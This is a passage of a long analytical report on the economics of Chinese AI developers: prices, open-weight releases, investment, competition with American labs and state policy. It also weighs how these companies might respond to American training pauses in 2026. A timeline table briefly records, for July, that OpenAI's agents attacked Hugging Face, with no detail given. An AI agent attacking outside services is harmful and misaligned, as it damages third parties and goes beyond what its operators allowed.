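Private funding was just as lopsided. Moonshot raised $500 million around the end of 2025 at a valuation of $4.3 billion, and a few weeks later Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Investors then became very keen on Chinese developers, but quickly lost interest. By late November, shares in MiniMax and Z.ai had fallen to about a tenth of their highs, although Z.ai still launched a $5 billion issue of shares and convertible bonds in the autumn. Anthropic made a record-setting stock-market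 debut, but its shares traded below the offer price within days.

Duane Kuang, who founded the Chinese venture-capital firm Qiming, told a Hong Kong forum that the gap in valuations reflects revenue and profitability, not model quality, because he considers the models very close (The Standard). Qiming was an early investor in Z.ai, so he has an interest in saying this, and the Epoch Capabilities Index shows a wider gap between the models. His claim about revenue is much easier to believe. It means that a Chinese developer cannot count on a better model to close the valuation gap, because it would still have to find paying customers.

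### How each side expects to earn

OpenAI and Anthropic sell subscriptions to their chatbots and coding tools and charge other companies for access to their models. Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out computing power for AI, and Microsoft and Google also build AI into their office software. These businesses all do best with a model that is better than the competition's, because a law firm or a software company will pay much more for one that makes fewer mistakes. Kenneth Hao of the investment firm Silver Lake told the same Hong Kong forum that frontier models can make the top fifth of employees a hundred times as productive in research and development. Hao is an investor, and his figure is hard to take literally, but people who believe even a small part of it will pay for frontier models.

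American companies have not fully worked out how to earn money from AI either. Google's managers admit that its AI answers and Gemini chatbot do not yet bring in as much advertising revenue as ordinary search links.

Large Chinese companies more often use their models as part of other products and services they sell. Alibaba has connected its Qwen app to its shopping, travel and delivery services, and its managers say 250 million people have used the app's agent to shop with AI for the first time. Tencent's advertising revenue rose by 19% in the third quarter and its cloud revenue by 35%, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc*. ByteDance sells models and computing power through its cloud arm, Volcano Engine, and Xiaomi puts models into phones and cars. A model can help choose advertisements or run a shop without being the best in the world, so these businesses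 depend less on having a frontier model than Anthropic's does.

AI already makes money in China through cloud computing. Alibaba's cloud division earned an adjusted operating profit of 8.8 billion yuan in the third quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, is aiming for $100 billion a year in revenue from outside customers by 2030. 饶 (2026) reports in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* that the division that trains the Qwen models and runs the apps lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of only 4.4 billion. More usage increases that loss unless users pay, because every answer uses computing power.

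### The price war and the reluctance to pay

Many Chinese users expect AI to cost almost nothing, partly because AI companies have cut their own prices so sharply. In May 2024, DeepSeek priced its V2 model at 1 yuan per million tokens of input (a token is a piece of text, roughly a word). Within about two weeks, ByteDance undercut it at 0.8 yuan, Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97%, and Baidu made two of its models free. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the business site 36Kr that summer that he hadn't meant to start a price war. He said DeepSeek's price was slightly above its costs, and he hadn't expected anyone to match it at a loss.

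The large technology companies could afford to sell model access at a loss because low prices bring customers to their clouds, where they also buy storage and computing power. A start-up that sells only models has no other income to cover such losses.

Businesses in China are also reluctant to subscribe to software. Big companies and public bodies often want a system installed on their own machines and adapted to their needs, and Z.ai earned about 85% of its revenue from such installations in the first half of 2025. Each installation takes work, so revenue does not grow as easily as it does with subscriptions. MiniMax found it easier to earn abroad, where it made more than 70% of its sales. 饶 reports that merchants on the big shopping platforms complain that AI-made product pictures can be distorted and that they have little reason to keep using paid tools.

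Lei Jun, the founder of Xiaomi, told a business summit in November that few companies had found a profitable way to use AI and that he felt "a sense of anxiety". Tencent's Lau expects AI products to bring in revenue and then profit as usage grows, but says nobody knows when, according to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落*.

The picture has changed somewhat in 2026, because agents that do office work or write code use far more tokens than chatbots do, and some customers will pay for them. Z.ai raised the price of its coding subscription by about 30% in February. Baidu's revenue from outside customers' token use was more than twelve times that of a year earlier, though the company does not disclose the earlier figure. WorkBuddy, Tencent's office agent, has over 10 million daily users, who together use more than 100 trillion tokens a day. That is around 10 million tokens per person. At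 DeepSeek's 2024 price, the input alone would have cost each user 10 yuan a day. Employers might pay that for an office assistant, though few individuals would.

### Why Chinese companies give models away

Chinese customers' reluctance to pay for AI models helps explain why so many Chinese developers release open-weight models. A company gives up little by publishing a model that hardly anyone at home would have paid for, and it gains attention abroad that it could not afford to buy. Foreign customers who would never send their data to a server in China can run the model on their own machines. This also helps developers that are short of chips, because other people supply the computing power.

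Alibaba has a further reason to give Qwen away, since companies that build on it may rent Alibaba's servers to run it.

Liang gave less commercial reasons. He told 36Kr that publishing was more a matter of culture than of business, that engineers are proud when others build on their work, and that a closed model gives only temporary protection against competitors. That pride also had practical value for DeepSeek, because it competes for researchers with much richer rivals.

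Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead because they attract money and talent. But in July 2025, after DeepSeek's success, Moonshot released Kimi K2 with open weights. Justin Wong, one of its engineers, wrote in a blog post that the first reason was to earn a reputation. Another was help from outside developers, who adapted the model to other hardware within a day. He also thought that publishing the weights forced the company to meet higher technical standards, because it could not hide a weak model behind a polished app.

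Most of these reasons are strongest for a company that is behind. Alibaba has kept some of its largest models, such as Qwen3-Max, closed, which suggests that it is less willing to release models openly when it thinks it can sell them. If Chinese developers caught up with American ones, more of them might start charging for their models.

### Is it customers, American rivals or belief?

There is good evidence that customer demand drives much of the investment. Alibaba's cloud revenue from outside customers rose 64%, and its AI products have grown at triple-digit rates for thirteen straight quarters. Baidu reports that more customers are paying in advance and signing longer contracts. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, complained that serving customers used up most of its computing power, while OpenAI could devote enormous amounts to next-generation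 research.

However, some of that demand comes from the AI industry itself. Alibaba counts training and other work by AI labs among the sources of its cloud growth, alongside carmakers, banks and biotechnology companies. It also bought about 36% of Moonshot for some $800 million, and the Financial Times reported that it paid partly in vouchers for its own cloud. When a start-up uses an investor's money to rent servers so it can catch up with Anthropic, the cloud company records a sale, but the spending depends on the AI race rather than on demand from people who use AI in their work.

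Alibaba is also spending well ahead of demand. Wu says that a cloud company has to invest first and that he expects to recover the money within three years. Alibaba invested 118 billion yuan between April and September, and recovering that in three years would take about 39 billion a year in cash from that half-year's equipment alone. Its entire cloud division earns an operating profit of about 35 billion a year. That figure is after depreciation, so it understates the cash the division generates, but Wu's expectation still relies on years of fast growth.

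Tencent is further from breaking even on AI. Its AI products cost it about 15 billion yuan in the third quarter, reducing its operating profit from 83.3 billion to 68.1 billion. Together with the loss at Alibaba's lab and apps, the total was almost 26 billion yuan ($3.8 billion) in three months. This is probably the best available measure of how much the two companies spend on AI beyond what users pay for, and motives other than sales matter most for this spending.

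Some of those motives come from competition with American companies. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the company's AI staff this autumn that they should measure their models against the best in the world and could draw level with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】傳張一鳴揚言字節AI最快2029年追平OpenAI與Anthropic* (2026). ByteDance is offering these staff shares that track the value of its AI business, so they stand to earn more if it catches up, as The Business Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance plans US$6 billion buyback at US$400 billion valuation* reports. In an internal letter at the end of 2025, Yang set Moonshot the goal of surpassing Anthropic. ByteDance is also preparing a personal agent, codenamed Spell, to compete with one that Meta launched in September.

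Chinese companies compete with one another at least as hard. Alibaba announced its three-year plan of more than 380 billion yuan in February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1. Pony Ma, Tencent's founder, compared his company's earlier AI efforts to a ship "full of leaks" (Boursorama's *Tencent : croissance ralentie du chiffre d'affaires au 3T*). When he praised its new Hy4 model in November, he said it had reached the level of China's top models, meaning Qwen and DeepSeek rather than Claude. An American slowdown would not reduce that competition.

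The third motive is belief in human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI). Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's goal was AGI and that China could not remain a follower forever. Wu told investors in February 2025 that AGI was Alibaba's first goal, and in September he called it only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. He argued on commercial grounds that wages make up about half of the world economy, so a machine that could do most human work would create the largest industry ever. Two days after Z.ai's listing, its co-founder Tang Jie warned at the Beijing conference that the gap with the United States might be widening.

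Wu's statements are hard to reconcile with Astral Codex Ten's view that the Chinese do not really believe in superintelligence. But executives can talk about AGI without acting on it, and such talk helps them recruit and sell shares, so their actions are better evidence of what they believe. Liang funded DeepSeek with his hedge fund's money and for a long time showed little interest in selling anything, as someone who believed in superintelligence would. Zhang has accepted years of falling margins and has told his staff to be patient instead of using other people's outputs to climb the rankings temporarily. Wu may well believe in superintelligence, but he budgets like the head of an ordinary cloud company. Alibaba's finance chief, Toby Xu, promises "disciplined investments" with a focus on returns, and Wu is prepared to lower his targets when the chips he needs become harder to get.

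### What would change if American companies slowed

Chinese companies would keep spending to serve existing customers even if the West slowed down. A carmaker that rents Alibaba's servers, or an office that uses WorkBuddy, would have reason to keep paying without any new American models. This is probably the largest part of Chinese companies' AI spending, though none of them publishes how it divides its computing power between customers and training.

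Contracts and construction also commit the companies to spending for some time. Tencent has signed long-term agreements and expects to spend at about the current rate through 2027. Wu expects 2027 and the first half of 2028 to be Alibaba's heaviest period of investment. American pauses as short as those of 2026 could hardly have a visible effect on budgets like these. When Tencent's and Alibaba's managers explained their plans to investors in November, they talked about chip restrictions, prices and demand.

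A Western slowdown could affect spending on training larger models to catch up with the Americans. If the frontier moved more slowly, ByteDance could reach it sooner for the same money, or in 2029 for less. Zhang would probably choose to reach it sooner, because Alibaba and Tencent would try to take his users if he cut his budget. A slowdown would remove one reason to keep raising these budgets, but it would not in itself be a reason to reduce them.

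Start-ups such as Moonshot and Z.ai are the most exposed to an American slowdown because they depend on investors whose mood changes fast. A slowdown might persuade those investors that Chinese developers could compete. It might equally persuade them that AI was a worse investment than they had thought, and the start-ups would then have to train smaller models. For years DeepSeek was the exception, because it did not depend on outside investors.

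In November the United States made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, which gives some evidence of how the companies respond when they are forced to change their plans. Tencent had meant to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and is now considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar shifts. Wu has also said that Alibaba may reduce its long-term investment, which included a plan for more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032 (The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*). So even a measure aimed directly at the companies' computing power has so far mostly changed which suppliers they buy from. A pause at OpenAI should affect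 their spending less, because it would not take away anything they have already budgeted for.

Chinese companies may well cut their AI budgets in 2028 whatever American companies do. Tencent expects its spending to decline that year, Alibaba wants to stop spending more cash than it brings in by the second half, and JPMorgan expects the growth of AI investment worldwide to slow sharply by then. If American companies were also holding back at that point, a fall in Chinese spending would not show that China had followed them, because its companies might just have finished building.

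## Would Chinese companies profit from pressing on while American rivals slowed?

If American companies held back, Chinese ones could take customers and prestige from today's leaders. They would also have reason to hurry because they compete fiercely with one another. Profits are less certain, since a sale that an American company loses doesn't automatically go to a Chinese one.

### Rivals at home

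If every American company stopped training models, Alibaba would still have to compete with DeepSeek. Chinese developers released five strong models in eight weeks in the summer of 2026, from Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June to Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max in early August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'* (2026). The "death zone" is the area on a chart of price against quality where a model either costs more than DeepSeek's without being better, or costs the same and is worse. Chinese models can fall into it as easily as American ones.

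DeepSeek is under pressure too. Reuters' *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) describes V4 Pro, released in August, as an attempt to regain ground against domestic rivals. DeepSeek's cheaper model, V4 Flash, had unexpectedly beaten the April preview of V4 Pro in several independent tests. In June, the company also took outside investment for the first time, so it now has investors to satisfy.

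China's AI market keeps getting more crowded, and prices keep falling. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that three big companies from other parts of the tech industry have started building language models, much as if Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash had done so in the United States. Tencent is selling its Hy4 model at half price until the end of the year, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. The smaller Hy4 flash costs 0.5 yuan per million input tokens, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*, which is half the price that started the 2024 price war.

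A company that paused in this market could lose its users quickly. On Cursor, a popular code editor, the most-used model changed nearly every month in 2025, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. If Chinese customers switch as readily, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. They might all prefer to train less often and spend less, but any company that slowed down alone would lose business to the rest. An agreement among the Chinese companies or an order from the state could change this.

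### Prestige and researchers

Chinese developers already get a lot of attention at home for catching up. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) celebrates Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the largest open model in the world. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China says about 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face now start from a Chinese one. A Chinese company that passed OpenAI or Anthropic would presumably be far more famous, and some founders clearly want this. When Elon Musk predicted in June that China would not match Anthropic's Fable model before early 2027, Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie replied "Won't take that long" (Hindustan Times' *The Brains Who Powered China's Surprising AI Leap*).

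Prestige helps with hiring. Chinese developers have brought home computer scientists who trained in the United States, and DeepSeek wants to at least double its staff. More researchers might move during a long American slowdown, especially those who dislike working under new restrictions. But researchers also want computing power for their experiments, and American labs would still have far more of it. The pauses of 2026 were too short to show which consideration matters more.

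### The cost of leading

A company that overtakes the leader can no longer save money by imitating it. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says Chinese equivalents usually arrive four to six months after OpenAI or Anthropic launches a model with a new ability. It also reports, from an unnamed source, that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if ChatGPT had not shown that language models were a good bet. A Chinese company that drew level with the Americans would have to make such bets itself. Some would fail, and its Chinese rivals could copy the ones that worked.

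It would also need more chips. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the top Chinese labs, even counting what those labs rent abroad. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April that start-ups are especially short of compute, partly because they have less money.

The American rule on overseas data centres, which took effect on 19 November, worsens the chip shortage for some companies more than for others. Paul Triolo, a consultant, says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on Nvidia chips abroad, while other developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether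 Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Alibaba says it is already training its next Qwen model on chips of its own design, so the shortage may ease. But its managers expect the pace of new models to become "more controllable" only as capacity grows in 2027 and 2028.

A Chinese company that attracted many of Anthropic's users would have to divide its scarce chips between serving them and training its next model. An American company that had paused training would have spare chips, which it could use to serve customers more cheaply.

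### Where would the lost revenue go?

ChinaTalk argues that a slowdown would cost American companies money, but that the lost revenue would not necessarily flow to Chinese ones. A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose American companies lose revenue *R*. The gain for Chinese developers is then

*R* × *z* × *p* × *h*,

where *z* is the share of the lost work that moves to Chinese models, *p* is the Chinese price as a fraction of the American one, and *h* is the share of that work for which the customer pays the developer. Customers who run an open-weight model on their own machines often pay the developer nothing.

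The relative price, *p*, varies widely. Z.ai charges $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, while Anthropic charges $10 for Claude Sonnet 5, according to The Business Times' *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, so *p* is 0.44. In July, DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million input tokens for V4 Flash, which it has since retired, while OpenAI charged $5 for GPT-5.5, so *p* was about 0.03. If half the lost work moved to Chinese models and their developers were paid for half of that, Chinese companies would earn about 11 cents for every dollar the Americans lost at Z.ai's relative price, and less than one cent at DeepSeek's.

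The shares of one half are guesses, and lower prices would lead people to use more AI, which would raise the Chinese total. Even 11 cents for each dollar the American companies lost could matter a lot to a small company. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. If the two American companies lost a fifth of their revenue, and the Chinese six gained 11 cents for each dollar lost, the revenue of the Chinese six would rise by 22%. At DeepSeek's relative price, it would rise by between 1% and 2%.

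More revenue does not necessarily mean more profit, either. *Virtual Fireside*, a newsletter discussion of Chinese AI, points out that when products are nearly identical and customers can switch at no cost, competition pushes margins towards zero.

American companies have little revenue to lose in China. Anthropic does not offer its services there, and people who want Claude have to use a virtual private network and pay an intermediary. The Business Times describes a video creator in Chengdu who did this until Anthropic blocked his account again, then switched to OpenAI's coding tool rather than a Chinese one. He is only one customer, but his case shows that some people in China will go to a lot of trouble for a better model. If American models stopped improving, these customers would have less reason to bother, though the sums involved are probably small.

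**The United States and Europe.** Most of the money is in these markets, where Chinese models are already popular. *The Undercut*, a newsletter article that relays figures from CNBC, says that since February Chinese models have handled at least 30% of the tokens that businesses send through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. The share was 4.5% a year earlier. However, businesses use OpenRouter because it makes switching easy, so its customers probably care about price more than most. Qian's warning in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* against mistaking examples for the whole landscape seems to apply here. Eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in the month to August were Chinese, but Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 categories of task.

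In June, the American government used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for 18 days. American companies' use of Chinese models surged, and the Chinese share had not fallen back once Fable returned. This is the best evidence against ChinaTalk's argument, because it shows that customers move when an American model disappears and may not all return. But Chinese models had been gaining since February, and the shutdown was much more severe than a pause in training, which would leave every existing American model on sale. A long delay in releasing new models would be closer to what happened in June.

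Customers who find a Chinese model good enough already have a reason to switch, because it is cheaper. A Los Angeles entrepreneur told The Business Times that GLM-5.2, which he runs on his own server, is as good as Claude for about 70% of his daily work. Anthropic loses such customers' business even without a slowdown, and Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, may earn nothing from them because they run the model themselves.

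Other customers pay for quality, and the gap between American and Chinese models is still considerable, though it depends on the test. CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 completed 12% of GDPx, a set of tasks in areas such as finance, law and cybersecurity, compared with 5.4% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and 2.7% for GLM-5.3. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, OhmyNews reports that DeepSeek's model scored almost 20 points below Claude Opus 5 without tools but matched it when both could search the web and run code.

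If no company offers a model good enough for some new job, customers will not spend the money yet. If only OpenAI and Anthropic slowed, Google or Meta would be the obvious alternative for buyers who wanted an American supplier. Chinese companies would gain much more from a slowdown long enough for them to catch up, because customers would no longer have better quality as a reason to stay with American suppliers. ChinaTalk's argument is therefore much more convincing for a six-month slowdown than for a two-year one.

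Either the American or the Chinese government could also cut Chinese companies off from their new customers. Some American agencies have banned DeepSeek from government devices, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could impose financial sanctions on Chinese developers if it found that they had stolen intellectual property. Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models.

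There is less evidence about Europe. *模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that speakers at a technology conference in Lisbon in November said more and more foreign companies were adopting open models, but it gives no figures. European buyers have a local alternative in Mistral, a French developer that publishes open models.

Chinese companies would probably gain the most users in developing countries. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) describes a scenario in which Western companies retreat to premium customers and government contracts after a crash, while cheap Chinese models take over in developing economies, as happened with mobile phones. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told the Los Angeles Times that many countries do not want to take sides yet.

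But Chatham House describes a retreat from these markets, and American companies could slow their research without retreating. They can also cut prices, as OpenAI did this summer by 80% for one version of GPT-5.6. Free models are not always cheap to run, either. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a download of about 1.56 terabytes and needs a server with around eight specialised Nvidia processors. Chinese companies could win a large share of these markets and still earn little there, at least for some years. The Chinese government might value the influence more than the companies value the revenue.

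### What Chinese companies have done since July

The table lists Chinese releases and plans alongside events in the United States. The Chinese dates come mainly from DeepSeek's release list, CafeF, Xinhua and United Daily News' *不聽美企喊放慢？* (2026), a Taiwanese report on figures from the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei.

| 2026 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **July** | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
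| **August** | Alibaba launches Qwen3.8-Max; DeepSeek releases V4 Pro (13th); Z.ai releases GLM-5.3 | OpenAI announces a two-week stop to some reinforcement learning (18th) |
| **September** | DeepSeek releases V4.1-Flash (10th); Xiaomi releases MiMo-V2.6; Alibaba plans a Qwen model of 5–10 trillion parameters (22nd) | Amodei calls for pacing; OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| **October** | DeepSeek updates V4.1-Flash (17th); Moonshot launches Kimi K3.1 Pro (23rd) | OpenAI resumes training (1st) |
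| **November** | Moonshot publishes Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights and Tencent announces Hy4 (4th); Alibaba previews Qwen4-Max; Z.ai releases GLM-5.4 (23rd) | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra; Anthropic announces its pretraining delay (30th) |

Chinese companies kept developing new models. Nikkei counted 16 releases from ten companies in September, including models for images and speech. Alibaba's plan for a Qwen model two to four times the size of its current flagship came in the same month as Amodei's first essay.

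It is harder to show that they sped up because the Americans had paused. BenchLM, a site that tracks AI models, counted two new language models from eight leading Chinese companies in the first quarter of 2026, 17 in the second and 20 in the third. Nearly all of the increase came before OpenAI's first training pause. Many of the September models were small, cheap versions, which developers were making because agents use so many tokens. A count of releases is also a poor measure of how fast the best models are improving.

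Three of the big Chinese models are late or have yet to appear, and nobody has attributed the delays to caution. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person familiar with the matter, who blamed American safeguards against distillation and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot's Kimi K4 could slip to the middle of 2027 for similar reasons. etnet reports that Moonshot has begun to distil models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to use. DeepSeek (2026) said in September that V4.1-Pro was on its way but gave no date, and the model had not appeared by early November.

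Some Chinese companies took safety measures, but without visibly slowing down. Moonshot limited its October model's ability to carry out cyberattacks (China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026)). It published the weights 12 days later, as promised. Tencent removed material on hacking from Hy4's training data and had its security teams test the model. Z.ai, by contrast, advertised GLM-5.3 in August as a match for Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cybersecurity.

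Alibaba has kept Qwen4-Max closed, three months after it promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. It sells the new model only by monthly subscription, which looks like a commercial decision.

Of the Chinese companies, ByteDance comes closest to having chosen a slower route. Zhang Yiming banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. One report says he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. Another says he thought copying Claude could close the gap but would make it hard to surpass Claude, so he may have given up the shortcut in order to win.

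No major Chinese developer seems to have officially answered the calls for pacing. The closest to a reply came from a DeepSeek engineer who had worked on V4.1. He rejected the idea and said he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. This is one employee's opinion, but it suggests that some people at DeepSeek see an American slowdown as a reason to carry on. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, was more cynical. "No company will actually slow down," he told Qi (2026) in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times. He thinks every company wants its competitors to slow down while it continues.

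In 2023, some Chinese companies held back models for three to six months, waiting for permission to release them while regulators wrote rules for generative AI, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

All this is weak evidence of how the companies would respond to a serious slowdown. The only American restraint in these months was a few weeks of paused training at one company and a postponed start at another. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* counts at least ten to twelve models that American labs launched or updated in September, so a manager at Alibaba or Moonshot would hardly have noticed a gap to exploit.

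Most of the Chinese releases were also under way before the pauses began. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 that July, so K3 arrived on Moonshot's usual six-month schedule. DeepSeek had previewed V4 Pro in April. Any reaction to the autumn's pauses would appear mainly in models released in 2027, and by then the chip rule will have had its own effect. If those models are late, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay was due to American restraint.

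## How far does the Chinese state set the pace of AI development?

Chinese AI companies compete too hard for any of them to slow down alone, so a deliberate slowdown in China would probably require an order from the state. The Communist Party could give one, but it might not want to, because it expects AI to help the economy grow. The state also funds part of the industry and influences which chips companies use, but it has mostly let them decide which models to train.

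### What the plans aim for

Four documents set out national policy on AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the first two, and the legislature approved the other two in March 2026.

| Document | Main targets |
|---|---|
| **New Generation AI Development Plan** (July 2017) | Level with the most advanced countries by 2020, ahead in some technologies by 2025, the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030; a core AI industry of over 1 trillion yuan ($149bn) by 2030 |
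| **"AI Plus" opinions** (August 2025) | Adoption of new smart devices and AI agents above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030 |
| **15th Five-Year Plan** (March 2026) | Core digital industries at 12.5% of GDP; research spending up by at least 7% a year to 2030 |
| **Government work report** (March 2026) | GDP growth of 4.5–5% in 2026; new "hyper-scale" computing clusters, with no size given |

Only the 2017 plan openly aims for world leadership in AI. It describes AI as "a new focus of international competition" and as a matter of national security (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017), and people who believe China is racing often quote it. However, its 2030 target for the core AI industry is set in yuan, and a country can meet that target without building a frontier model. China's industry ministry put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, so China passed the target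 five years early, while its best models were still months behind the American ones.

The 2017 plan also did not foresee how important large language models would become. It lists natural-language understanding as one of many technologies, alongside swarm intelligence and brain-inspired computing. Later that year the science ministry chose Baidu to lead work on self-driving cars, Alibaba on city management, Tencent on medical imaging and the speech-recognition company iFlytek on voice. A hedge fund later founded DeepSeek, which no ministry had planned. This roughly fits the plan's "market-dominant" principle, which leaves technical choices to companies and planning, support and regulation to the government.

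"AI Plus", the policy of putting AI into every part of the economy, first appeared in the government's 2024 work report, according to Kong and Li (2026) in *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”*, a background brief from the National University of Singapore. The full version, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), covers science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and cooperation abroad. It includes farm robots, virtual teachers and AI companions for the elderly. Frontier models appear mainly among the supporting measures, where the State Council promises help with more efficient training, AI chips and very large computing clusters. A follow-up plan for manufacturing, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for three to five general-purpose models to be in deep use in factories.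 The State Council gives no method for measuring the 70% and 90% targets, so they are less precise than they look.

*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, a newsletter article, notes that the plan repeats many formulations from the AI Plus opinions almost word for word. The plan's military aims include a shift to "intelligentised" warfare (Janes), but otherwise it mostly treats AI as something for other industries to use. None of its 20 headline indicators measures how capable Chinese models are.

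The five-year plan's most forceful language is about chips. According to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), China promises "extraordinary measures" to become a leader in AI, quantum technology and other fields. But the plan uses that phrase for technologies that foreign countries could cut off, including integrated circuits, machine tools and basic software, and doesn't list AI models among them. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) points out that this was the first five-year plan since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips. The planners seem more worried about those restrictions than about the gap between Chinese models such as Qwen and American models such as Claude.

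The Chinese government's *Report on the work of the government* places AI Plus among measures against weak demand, a slumping property market and local debt. Its growth target of 4.5–5% is the lowest in decades. At a State Council study session in February, Premier Li Qiang called for large-scale commercial use of AI and better coordination of data, computing power and electricity, according to a report on the State Council's website.

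### How much the state spends

*Evaluating China's AI ambitions under the 15th Five Year Plan* (Gruzer, 2026) describes a state venture capital fund of 1 trillion yuan for AI, robotics and other new technologies, but that is the amount the government hopes to raise. When the central government launched the fund in December 2025, it put in 100 billion yuan and expected local governments, state companies and private investors to supply the rest. The fund has ten years to invest and another ten to sell its stakes. Even if it raises the full amount, it will invest an average of 100 billion yuan a year across several industries, less than the 118 billion that Alibaba alone invested between April and September.

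Two other national funds have narrower purposes. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, set up in 2025, has 60 billion yuan ($9 billion) for AI companies. The third phase of the state's chip fund, set up in 2024, has almost six times as much, at 344 billion yuan ($51 billion).

Local governments provide smaller amounts. In 2025 Shanghai announced 1 billion yuan of vouchers, 600 million of it for computing power and the rest for the use of models and data. Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan a year in vouchers for training, which cover up to half of a company's bill, or 60% for a start-up, with a limit of 10 million yuan ($1.5 million) per company. That is useful to a small business adapting an existing model, but it would be a very small part of the cost of training a frontier model.

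City investment funds matter more to developers. In March 2025, Z.ai raised more than 1 billion yuan, over three times its 2024 revenue, from investors that included Hangzhou's state funds. A start-up in that position has good reason to do what the government wants, and it might expect the state to rescue it if an order to slow down frightened its private investors.

The state also pays for computing centres. Since 2022, the "East Data, West Computing" programme has encouraged companies to build data centres in western provinces, where land and electricity are cheap. The Five-Year Plan would link these and other centres into a national network, with a platform that monitors computing power and directs it to users. The network is needed partly because many of the centres have been underused. Reuters reported in 2025 that many were using only 20% to 30% of their capacity. Local governments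 had built them because AI was a national priority, but often placed them far from customers or equipped them with chips that developers found difficult to use.

In one of the few attempts to add up public and private investment, Bank of America forecast that in 2025 the Chinese government would spend about $56 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment, and the large internet companies about $24 billion. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are now investing at a combined rate of over $100 billion a year, so they have probably overtaken the government, unless public spending has risen as fast. The forecast's categories are also loose, since money spent on a half-empty data centre in Gansu counts the same as money spent on one where Alibaba is training Qwen.

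The American federal government spends far less on AI directly. Its civilian agencies put around $3 billion a year into AI research, while Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta invested $207 billion in one quarter. The two governments' spending on chips is much closer. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in grants for factories, plus a tax credit, compared with China's $51 billion fund. A grant is also worth more to a company than the same amount from a fund that takes shares in return. American states also give data centres tax breaks, which cost at least ten states more than $100 million a year each, according to Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies.

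If Beijing withdrew its money, start-ups and chipmakers would suffer most. The internet giants would carry on because they pay for their own models. Public money also does not easily buy everything that developers lack. Qian notes that China's specialised training data industry is still at a very early stage despite central government encouragement, and warns that foreigners often mistake ambitions in Chinese policy documents for achievements.

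### Chips, deals and people

The state has more influence over the hardware. In September 2025, China's internet regulator told big technology companies to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, according to the Financial Times. Two months later, Reuters reported that new data centres with any state funding had to use Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones. Some provinces halved electricity bills for data centres that ran on Chinese chips, which need more power for the same work.

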